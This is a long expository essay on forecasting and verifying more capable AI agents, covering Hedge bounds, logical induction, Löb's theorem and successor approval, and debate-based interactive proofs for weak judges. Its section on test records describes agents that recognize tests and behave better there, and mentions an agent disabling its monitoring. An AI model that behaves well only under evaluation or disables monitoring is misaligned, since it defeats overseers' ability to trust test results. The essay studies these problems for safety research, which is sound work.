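To see where 186 comes from, let N be the number of models, T the number of rounds, and e^(−η) the factor by which an error reduces a weight. If models with a share q of the total weight are wrong in some round, the forecaster errs with probability q, and the total weight is multiplied by

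1 − q + qe^(−η) ≤ e^(−ηq + η²/8).

The inequality is due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. If she makes L errors in expectation over all the rounds, the final total is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). The best model, with m errors, has a weight of e^(−ηm), which can't exceed the total. It follows that

L − m ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

With η = 0.0743, each of the two terms is about 93. In general, the best choice of η gives a bound of √((T/2) ln N). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves a simpler bound twice as large, or 372 errors here.

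The random choice in step 2 is essential. Suppose one model always answers yes and another always answers no. An agent that can foresee a deterministic forecaster's answers can make all 10,000 wrong, although one of the two models is right at least half the time. If the forecaster uses Hedge and the agent can't foresee her random choices, her expected number of errors is at most 59 more than the better model's.

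Accuracy falls surprisingly little as she adds models. Using a million models instead of 1,000 raises the bound only from 186 to 263, although she then has to run all of them. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no method can improve on this rate of growth in the worst case.

The guarantee is useful only if the best model is accurate. If that model makes 300 errors, she can expect at most 486, but if it makes 4,800, the bound is 4,986, hardly better than tossing a coin. The bound also treats all errors equally. If every model on the list predicts that the agent will never disable its monitoring, she will predict the same, and if the agent does disable it, that will count as only one error in 10,000 predictions.

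### Prices for unproved statements

The best model of a deterministic agent is its own program, but this may be too slow to run. The forecaster then knows which calculation would answer her question but still needs a probability for the result. Under ordinary probability theory, however, if a statement about the program's output follows from arithmetic, she must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The novice facing RandomBlue had the same difficulty, because she knew the rules of chess but not their consequences.

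*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 percent. The traders are programs. On day n, each trader reads the prices and places orders, using computing time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Meanwhile, a separate program slowly proves theorems.

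A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and eventually make 50 cents on each. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one as follows:

1. List all the traders and admit one more each day.
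2. Give the traders budgets, and scale down any order that could lose more than its budget.
3. Combine all the orders, giving traders further down the list smaller and smaller weights, so that the combination can never lose more than $2.
4. Set prices at which the combined order can make at most a tiny profit.

If a single trader could make unlimited gains, the combination could too, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and the others can lose at most $2 in total. Step 4 prevents the combination from making unlimited gains, so no single trader can make them either.

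Step 4 works only if orders change gradually as prices change. Consider the statement "The price of this statement is below 50 cents." If a trader bought it at every price below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more, no price would balance the market. A trader that switches gradually from buying to selling must pass through some price at which it does neither.

### Programs too slow to run

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof exists that it always does so, and the program takes longer to run as its input n grows. For each n, the statement "The output for n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write but very slow to check. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the statement's price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, long before anyone could finish running the program on n. If the price kept falling to 99 cents or less, a trader could buy at those times, wait for the proofs of the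 individual statements and make unlimited profits.

The inductor may still be unable to predict which of the three numbers the program will output. It will learn only to give them probabilities that add up to about 1.

If the outputs look random, the inductor learns their frequencies. For example, it eventually gives about a 10 percent probability to the claim that a given extremely distant digit of π is a 7, as long as no efficient method can predict such digits. A sequence of statements looks random if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select a subset that is true more or less often than the rest.

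Even good probabilities can look badly calibrated if events are connected. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where one unpredictable digit per group makes all its statements true or all of them false. The right probability for each statement is 50 percent. But after a group of a billion true statements, at least 90 percent of all the statements so far have been true. The same could happen to a forecaster predicting a million copies of an agent that all respond to one event.

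### No deadline for learning

Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the limit, so they allow any finite number of errors, as does Legg's definition of learning to predict. One of those errors could be failing to foresee a disaster.

No program can calculate a general deadline for the learning either. Suppose a program could take any statement and any target price below $1 and give a day after which the price must stay above the target if the statement is provable. Someone could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against later and later deadlines for higher and higher targets. The search would find a proof if there was one, and otherwise the price would settle below $1 and eventually be below a target after its deadline. But no program can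 decide provability for every statement, so no program can calculate these deadlines for every statement. This doesn't rule out deadlines for some particular kinds of statement.

The construction also learns very slowly, because it excludes each trader until that trader's turn on the list. If the list is ordered by program length, a trader with a 300-bit program might not join until around day 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰).

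### Reasoners with the same computing power

A predictor isn't guaranteed to dominate every other predictor in its complexity class, meaning those whose computing time grows at the same rate. For example, the predictors in one class may spend up to c × 2ⁿ steps on the nth bit of a sequence, where each predictor has its own constant c. One predictor dominates another if the probability it gives to the actual sequence never falls below some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives. Solomonoff's method dominates every predictor in this class, but no program can carry it out.

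No predictor in the class dominates all the others. In one hypothetical sequence, the bits look like coin tosses to anyone who can't calculate them, and calculating bit n takes g × 2ⁿ steps, where g is the number of times n can be divided by 2. A predictor with c = 3 can calculate the bits for which g is 3 or less and has to guess the rest. One with c = 4 can also calculate bits 16, 48, 80 and so on, for which g is 4.

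On each of these extra bits, the rival gives the right answer a probability of 1 and the first predictor gives it a probability of one half. The first 3,200 bits include 100 of them, so the rival gives the whole sequence a probability 2¹⁰⁰ times higher, and the ratio keeps growing. However large a predictor's constant is, some rival has a larger one. The argument assumes there is no quicker way to guess the bits.

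A predictor whose computing time grows faster might still dominate the whole class. Hedge and logical induction similarly get their guarantees by using more computing time than the models or traders they have to match. Someone with less computing power than an agent can therefore hope to match predictors much weaker than herself, but all of them may predict the agent poorly.

### What a clean test record shows

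Testing requires no model of the agent. Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each use, and testers run 3,000 independent trials. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 0.1 percent. So if they see none, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. The 95 percent is how often such a test would catch at least one failure if the rate were 0.1 percent.

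An agent that fails 0.1 percent of the time would still fail 1,000 times a day if people used it a million times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. If the testers run 3,000 slight variations of one scenario, they may learn little more than from a single trial. If developers retrain the agent after every failure and repeat the same trials until it passes, the final result is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in new situations.

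If an agent can recognize tests, we can't assume that the tests resemble use, and an agent doesn't need to be intelligent to recognize them. In 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Greater capability makes the problem worse, because testers can remove only the clues they think of, and a more capable agent may notice other signs that a situation is a test. Training may have rewarded good behavior in situations that look like tests, so the agent could behave better in tests than elsewhere without intending to deceive anyone.

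Suppose that the agent recognizes a share r of the tests and never fails those, and that it treats the rest exactly like ordinary use. Its failure rate in testing is then only (1 − r)p, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a much weaker bound on p:

| Share of tests recognized | Bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 100% | none |

More trials can make up for partial recognition if the testers know an upper limit on r, but no number of trials helps if the agent recognizes them all.

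Testers can avoid artificial scenarios by letting the agent do its ordinary work and then inspecting a random 3,000 of its actions. Because they choose the actions after the agent has taken them, it can't tell which ones they will inspect. They must still be able to recognize a failure, and the failure may have done its damage by the time they find it.

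## Can a designer trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee?

A designer can approve a successor without foreseeing any of its actions if it can prove something about all of them at once. The most natural proof of this kind fails because the designer would have to prove that its own formal system never leads to false conclusions, which Löb's theorem rules out. Researchers have found several ways around this obstacle, but each either limits the successor or requires the designer to assume more.

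The designer here is an AI program that writes its own replacement. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) think people will likely build a less capable system that goes on to create a superintelligent one, rather than build the superintelligent one directly. People would then depend on the first system's reasoning about the second. Existing methods could verify that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but Soares and Fallenstein think verifying an artificial general that has to run an entire war would be a different problem altogether.

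### Statements about every action

The designer can't check what a smarter successor would do in every situation, for the same reason that a weaker player can't foresee all of Deep Blue's moves. Soares and Fallenstein use "Vingean reflection" to mean reasoning about a smarter agent without computing its actions in advance. Arbital's rule for such reasoning is that the successor's observations, internal states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers (phrases like "for every action"). Deep Blue's programmers reasoned in roughly this way. According to *Vingean reflection*, they knew how the machine searched the tree of possible moves, so they believed it would try to win.

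Most research on the problem uses agents that rely on formal proofs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) announces a paper on this work by Fallenstein and Soares. They think real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on proofs, but consider proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. People also use formal logic when they need very high reliability, for example in autopilot software.

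Suppose that the successor will run a hospital's power supply, and that an action is safe if it never leaves intensive care without electricity. The designer reasons in a formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic. It writes the successor so that it never acts without first finding a proof in T. The designer can then show from the code that

*for every action a, if the successor takes a, then T proves that a is safe.*

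This holds however the successor finds its actions and proofs. But the designer wants to conclude that every action the successor takes is in fact safe, and for that it needs another premise:

*for every action a, if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.*

If the designer had a proof about a particular action, it could follow that proof to its conclusion and wouldn't need the premise. But the designer has to approve the successor before the successor has found any proofs.

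### Löb's theorem

The missing premise looks harmless, since anyone who uses T presumably believes what T proves. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T already proves P. His theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Add the axiom "P is false" to T. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P, since P would otherwise be true.
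3. If the enlarged system contained a contradiction, T could prove P by assuming that P is false and deriving the contradiction. So by showing that T does not prove P, the enlarged system shows that it is itself consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent.
5. So T proves P.

Suppose T could prove the missing premise for every action, including switching off all the power. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that this action is safe. Since T can also prove that it is not safe, T would be inconsistent. A consistent designer can prove the premise only for actions it could already prove safe, so it must still check the successor's actions one at a time.

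Giving the successor stronger axioms doesn't help. Suppose the successor uses a system S with all of T's axioms and some more, so that S proves everything T proves. If T could prove that everything S proves is true, T could also prove that everything T itself proves is true, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

The same problem arises if the designer adopts a weaker standard, requiring only that its descendants never take an action without a proof in T that the action is safe. The successor will build its own replacement once T proves that the replacement meets this standard, so the designer again has to infer that the replacement meets it from the fact that T proves it does.

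This obstacle differs from undecidability because the designer has chosen a successor with a known design and lacks only a proof that T can be trusted. It also does not depend on speed, because "T proves" sets no limit on the length of a proof. A successor that searches for proofs a million times faster than the designer is no harder to approve than one that is equally fast.

### Successors with weaker axioms

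Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft about "tiling agents", which approve successors like themselves, so that the same design repeats like a tile. The simplest way around the problem is to give each successor weaker axioms than its designer's. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms saying that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ say the same about T₁, and so on. A designer that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because the missing premise, that whatever T₉₉ proves is true, is an axiom of T₁₀₀.

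Each generation uses up one level. After 100 generations, the current agent uses T₀ and can't approve even an exact copy of itself by this method. A designer could start with a system that contains all the numbered ones, which would let it trust any of them. But it would have to choose a particular numbered system for its successor, such as T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which would limit the number of later generations. Each successor can have any amount of computing power, but its axioms must be weaker than its predecessor's.

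Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built a step of this kind in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They use two copies of the logic, with the "inner" copy described inside the "outer" one. They had to show that if the inner copy proves a statement, the statement is true in the outer one. The argument has two parts:

1. Earlier work had shown that whatever the inner logic proves is true in every model of it, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms.
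2. Fallenstein and Kumar construct a particular model in which statements mean the same as they do in the outer logic. A statement that is true in this model is therefore true outside it.

To construct the model, they assume that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory can't prove there is one. The outer logic can use this assumption to justify trusting the inner logic, but the inner logic can't use it again to justify trusting another copy.

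### Avoiding the loss of strength

A designer might try to avoid running out of levels by using an endless series of systems, each trusting the next. Such a series can be consistent, but Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows what can go wrong. Suppose somebody has to press a button eventually. Every minute, the current agent either presses it or hands the job to a successor, and it hands over whenever it can prove that the button will still get pressed.

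The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or hand the task to its own successor. The successor will hand over only if it has proved that the button will get pressed. The first agent trusts the successor's proofs, so it hands over. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and every agent has proved something false.

A scheme called parametric polymorphism avoids both problems for some goals. All the agents use the same system, K, which is ordinary arithmetic with an extra symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. Under K's additional axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and K proves something about κ, the same thing is true of κ − 1. An agent may take an action only if K proves that it won't lead to a disaster within the next κ steps.

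Suppose that building a successor takes one harmless step. The designer can then argue as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps in which a disaster could happen.
2. If κ is greater than 0, building the successor uses up one step.
3. The successor will act only on a proof that no disaster will follow within κ steps. By the additional axioms, none will follow within κ − 1 steps.
4. One harmless step and κ − 1 more without a disaster make κ steps.

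The designer can therefore approve a successor that also uses K, and the successor can approve another in the same way. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because a proof about κ lets the designer draw a conclusion only about κ − 1.

People outside the system can see why K is trustworthy. If κ is 0, the additional axioms are trivially true, so everything K proves is true. That makes the axioms true when κ is 1, so everything K proves is true then too, and so on for every later number. It follows that no disaster will occur within any number of steps. K can't carry out this whole argument, because K would then prove its own consistency.

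The agents also don't procrastinate, because K never proves anything false. However, the scheme works much better for goals such as avoiding disasters for κ steps than for goals such as eventually pressing a button. When κ is 0, an agent has no grounds for trusting its successor to press the button. The successor can have much more computing power than the designer but not stronger axioms.

Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented a related scheme, model polymorphism, which can verify a system that replaces itself repeatedly, including the part that does the replacing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents this as an implementation of the approach in Fallenstein and Soares's report. The scheme has to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals rather than just one. Set theorists often study such assumptions, but anyone who relies on the proof has to accept an assumption that ordinary mathematics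 doesn't need. The scheme also puts no limit on the successor's speed.

### Trusting later probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he didn't prove that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. Soares and Fallenstein, however, reported that many of the same obstacles also arise in early probabilistic logics.

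Garrabrant and colleagues proved a positive result for logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to unproved statements much as a market prices shares. They showed that a logical inductor learns to trust its own later probabilities. If it learned only that it would give a statement a probability above 80 percent on some much later day, it would already give that statement a probability of at least about 80 percent.

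A market without this property would let a trader make money safely. Suppose that a share in "the later price of P will be above 80 cents" costs 50 cents today. A share that pays $1 if the later price is above 80 cents and P is true should then cost at least 40 cents. If it costs only 30 cents, a trader can buy one and sell 0.8 shares in the claim about the later price for 40 cents.

If the later price is 80 cents or less, both bets are worth nothing and the trader keeps the 10 cents. If it is higher, the trader owes 80 cents, but its share is now a share in P, which it can sell at the later price to cover the debt. The trader could repeat this whenever the market made the mistake, so a logical inductor can make mistakes of this size only finitely many times.

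The trust is only approximate, which lets the inductor handle self-reference. Consider the statement "On that later day, the price of this statement will be below 50 cents". If the inductor could predict that the price would be clearly above 50 cents, it could also predict that the statement would be false, so it shouldn't trust the price. In fact, the later price will be so close to 50 cents that the inductor can't predict which side it will be on. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for this by giving little weight to prices only slightly above the threshold.

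The later version of the inductor has the same axioms but may have used far more computing time and processed many more proofs. The inductor also learns that any given consistent formal system, even one stronger than its own, probably has no proof of a contradiction up to some enormous length. This is weaker than trusting everything the stronger system proves.

The theorem is about the inductor's own later beliefs, so it doesn't cover a successor with a different design. It also doesn't cover goals, and a successor with excellent beliefs could use them to cut off the hospital's power. Like the inductor's other guarantees, this one has no general bound on when it takes effect, so the inductor may trust its later prices too little or too much when it has to approve a successor.

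### Agents that maximize expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it has the chance to modify the other and doesn't prefer to. They also apply this definition to people deciding whether to trust an AI, and think this case may be even more important than an AI's trust in its successor.

Many agents don't even trust themselves in this sense. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. But an agent that decides after seeing heads gains nothing by paying, so it will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

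Updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by telling an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. One version chooses the response to every possible situation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues give an easy proof that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its results depend only on its behavior. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen all its actions never has to trust later reasoning.

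Another version chooses each action when the situation arises. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent also has no reason to modify itself, even though it knows only that it will follow its decision rule, not what it will choose. The proof assumes, among other things, that each self-modification changes the response to just one other situation, and that the agent values its future choice at least as highly as the best specific action it could force itself to take.

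They admit the last assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Suppose an agent must later choose between A, which it values at 7, and B, which it values at 4. If it hasn't yet worked out which it will choose, it might value the open choice at 5.5. It would then prefer to modify itself so that it has to choose A. The assumption excludes this by requiring the agent to value the open choice at 7 or more.

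A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, analyzes the case where the assumption is only approximately true. An agent that undervalues its future choice by some amount will prefer self-modification by at most that amount, which is 1.5 in the example. But to stop wanting to modify itself, the agent must learn to reduce the error to zero in every situation that a modification could affect, and the paper doesn't prove that it will.

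These theorems don't involve the agent's axioms, and the later self has no better beliefs than the earlier one. It has only done a calculation that the earlier self hadn't. Demski and colleagues hope to extend the results to agents with limited computing power by using logical induction. One difficulty is that an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They suggest extra conditions that might solve this, but have not proved that these conditions are enough.

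### Is the obstacle still important?

Some alignment researchers now think Löb's theorem matters less than it once seemed to. It was a natural concern when they expected AI to begin as a readable program that would improve its own code. Today's most capable systems are neural networks with enormous numbers of parameters, which nobody can read like code. An AI designing its successor would probably train a new network instead of editing itself.

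On this view, the AI engineer is uncertain about the new network in much the way a neuroscientist is uncertain about a brain. The engineer can run the network on any input, although it doesn't know which inputs the network will receive in use. It can learn about the network by experiment, without first solving any puzzle about self-reference. If people manage to align the first AI engineer more capable than they are, that engineer should be able to align its successor by similar methods.

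This is an argument by induction, and its supporters accept that people still have to align the first engineer. The later steps are also uncertain, because methods that work on one network may fail on a more capable one, especially if it can recognize tests. The risk of failure grows with each generation. If each engineer has a 99 percent chance of aligning its successor, the chance that 100 in a row succeed is about 37 percent.

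Researchers had a similar argument early on about self-modifying programs. A critic pointed out that an AI can choose modifications that are easy to verify, and that engineers already prove facts about complex programs without running into Löb's theorem. The reply was that those proofs follow a program's operations in detail. Nobody can do that for the millionth successor, which its predecessor will design using principles nobody yet knows. The first designer would have to argue that each generation reasons correctly about the next, which requires the missing premise.

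The critic also noted that people predict each other without hitting this obstacle. But ordinary human reasoning may not be reliable enough for a long series of modifications. An AI would have a 99 percent chance of getting through a billion modifications without a serious mistake only if the risk from each were no more than about 1 in 100 billion. Defenders of the research didn't know how to reach that level of confidence without something like formal proof. The requirement is much less strict for a short series of trained networks, or if people can find and correct mistakes along the way.

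A reader commenting on the forum post *seeking collaborators* thinks the obstacle is important for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but would prefer research on systems that keep part of their learning algorithm fixed. A simple example is a system that can change anything except its proof checker. People would have to trust the checker's axioms, but the system would never have to prove them trustworthy. It could gain any amount of computing power, but would need outside approval to adopt stronger axioms or a better checker.

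## Can a weaker party check answers it could not have found?

A weaker party can often check an answer that she could neither have found nor foreseen. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Finding these factors by hand took a huge amount of work, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in less than an hour. The factors are a certificate, which is extra information that makes a claim easy to check.

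Someone who could have predicted Cole's factors would have been as good at this problem as he was, but a checker doesn't need that ability because she is given the factors and only has to multiply them. She also doesn't need to know how Cole found them or whether he was honest, since the product of a wrong pair wouldn't equal the number he claimed to have factored.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes NP as a proof system with a very powerful prover and a much weaker verifier. The verifier reads the proof as if from a book and can't ask the prover questions.

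Many answers have no known short certificate that a weaker party could check. Deep Blue could show a novice its next move, but it had no short proof that the move was best.

### Asking questions

A checker can verify more if she can ask questions. Take two graphs, each a set of dots with lines joining some of them. They are the same if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. A list of which dot matches which is a certificate that they are the same. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair of different graphs, and two graphs with 20 dots each have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings to rule out.

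In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a way to check that two graphs differ:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to tell her which graph she started from.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Renaming the dots can't turn one into the other, so the prover will always answer correctly. If both graphs were hexagons, a shuffled copy could equally well have come from either one. The prover could then only guess, however powerful it was, and would be right half the time. If it falsely claimed that the graphs differ, its chance of passing 20 rounds would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

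The checker only has to shuffle dots, remember her coin tosses, and keep the tosses secret. A prover that saw them would pass every round.

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a weaker checker that a claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, introduced the idea in the 1980s. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives the two properties such a proof must have. Completeness means that an honest prover almost always convinces the checker of a true claim. Soundness means that a prover has at most a tiny chance of convincing the checker of a false claim, whatever strategy it uses. The weaker party relies on soundness because that property holds regardless of the prover's abilities or intentions.

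### How far questioning reaches

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that interactive proofs cover every problem a program can solve with polynomial memory. Polynomial memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program may still need exponentially many steps, so the checker can verify calculations that she could never carry out.

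The method rewrites the calculation as a sum of a polynomial's values. Suppose the prover claims to know the total over every way of setting 100 variables to 0 or 1. The sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, far too many for the checker to add up, so they proceed as follows:

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, sums over the other 99, and sends the result, a short polynomial in one variable.
2. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
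3. She picks a random number for the first variable. The prover now has to defend the short polynomial's value at that number, which is a claim about a sum over only 99 variables.
4. They repeat this until every variable has a number. The checker then calculates the original polynomial's value at those numbers herself.

If the total is false, the prover must send a false polynomial in step 1, because the true one would fail step 2. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three numbers. If the checker picks at random from a billion numbers, the false polynomial will almost certainly differ from the true one at the number she picks, and the prover will have another false claim to defend. Over 100 rounds, the chance that she accepts a false total is at most 300 in a billion.

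An honest prover has to calculate all these sums. For the hardest problems in the class, the prover needs only polynomial memory but may need exponential time. Shamir's theorem therefore doesn't help a system prove a claim that it can't establish itself. For example, a chess program that can't work out whether its position is won can't convince a checker that it is.

Later protocols are practical for more ordinary calculations, which the prover can do in polynomial time and the checker can verify in far less. According to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), two well-known protocols may require the prover to work longer than the calculation itself takes, by a constant or logarithmic factor.

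### Debate before a weak judge

These protocols require an exact definition of the right answer. But some questions, such as whether a long contract is sound, depend on human judgment. Theorists represent such judgment as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem does not hold for calculations that consult an arbitrary oracle. They get around this by having two provers compete.

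*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them was more truthful and useful.

Counting primes is one example. There are 78,498 primes below 1,000,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She also has to state how many are below 500,000. Her total is wrong, so her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points out a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice had given the right total, Bob could not have challenged it successfully.

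Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick calculations can use a debate between perfect players to settle any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Unlike Shamir's result, this one still holds when the calculations consult an oracle.

Real debaters won't play perfectly. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. Using the same network for both sides would help. The judge is another weak point, because people tend to reject sound arguments for conclusions they already disbelieve.

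The 2018 theorem also puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. To challenge Alice about primes with 1,000 digits, Bob would have to know the true counts, which no computer could find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't depend on T.

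The theorems about debate apply only if a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument, and if the debaters predict human judgments very accurately.

People often disagree, so in one version Alice gives a probability for each judgment. For example, when reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, she might estimate that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Small errors can add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires that changing each judgment's probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most about Kε, for some constant K.

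The number of judgments then grows with K², not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, however, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step.

### Lies that nobody can locate

Alice may not be able to write out a whole argument, but breaking it into parts gives her another way to hide an error. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, without finding a factor. Suppose Alice had told him that it was prime, divided the possible smaller factors into ten ranges, and claimed for each range that it contained no factor. Lucas would have known that at least one of the ten claims was false, but not which one to challenge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

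In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob gives each part a probability and doesn't have to find the false claim. Alice has to pick a part and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and her reward depends on how far off he is.

If Bob gives each range a 10 percent chance of containing the factor, Alice gains little, because she doesn't know where it is either. She will probably pick a range without the factor, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten and they repeat this, he will be off by about 1 point.

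The paper proves that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low using a limited multiple of her computing power. The main factor in that multiple is 2³ᑫ when Alice splits a claim into q parts, or about a billion for ten parts, so she has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answer to every part and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose Alice claims that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion needs all of 1,000 parts to be right, ρ is 1,000.

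The protocol may reject a true claim if every argument for it is unstable, but this is a safer error than accepting a false one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that three of the present authors found and fixed.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, return to a single prover because they doubt that one of two AI systems will reliably be honest. One of their methods works when a small share of wrong human judgments would not change the result. The prover commits to a list of judgments, and the checker tests a random sample. If more than 1 percent of the list is false, the chance that 500 random checks find no false entries is less than 1 percent.

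This wouldn't work for a contract that a single misplaced comma could ruin, because when the result depends on every judgment, the checker has to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can handle every calculation with an oracle.

### Models that prove their own answers

An interactive proof needs a prover that can answer the checker's questions. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed training models to do this. Their "self-proving" models give an answer and then prove to a fixed checking program that it is correct.

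For example, a model might output 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, along with the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

Training affects only how often the model succeeds in proving its answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) and Chen and colleagues explain that this success rate is an average over the questions the model is likely to receive, while the checker is sound against every prover. A badly trained model will fail to prove many of its answers, but the checker still won't accept false ones.

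This guarantee requires a suitable checking program. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), the checker and the prover are trained together. This could extend the method to questions for which nobody can write a checker, but the resulting protocol may not be mathematically sound. The goal in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) is a learned checker that accepts no false reasoning on most problems, provided the problems resemble those used in training.

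Repeating a check may not help much if the checker is a person. Three independent checks would reduce the share of false steps she misses from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, but if she misses a step because she has misunderstood something, she will probably miss it every time.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they contain 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

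The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

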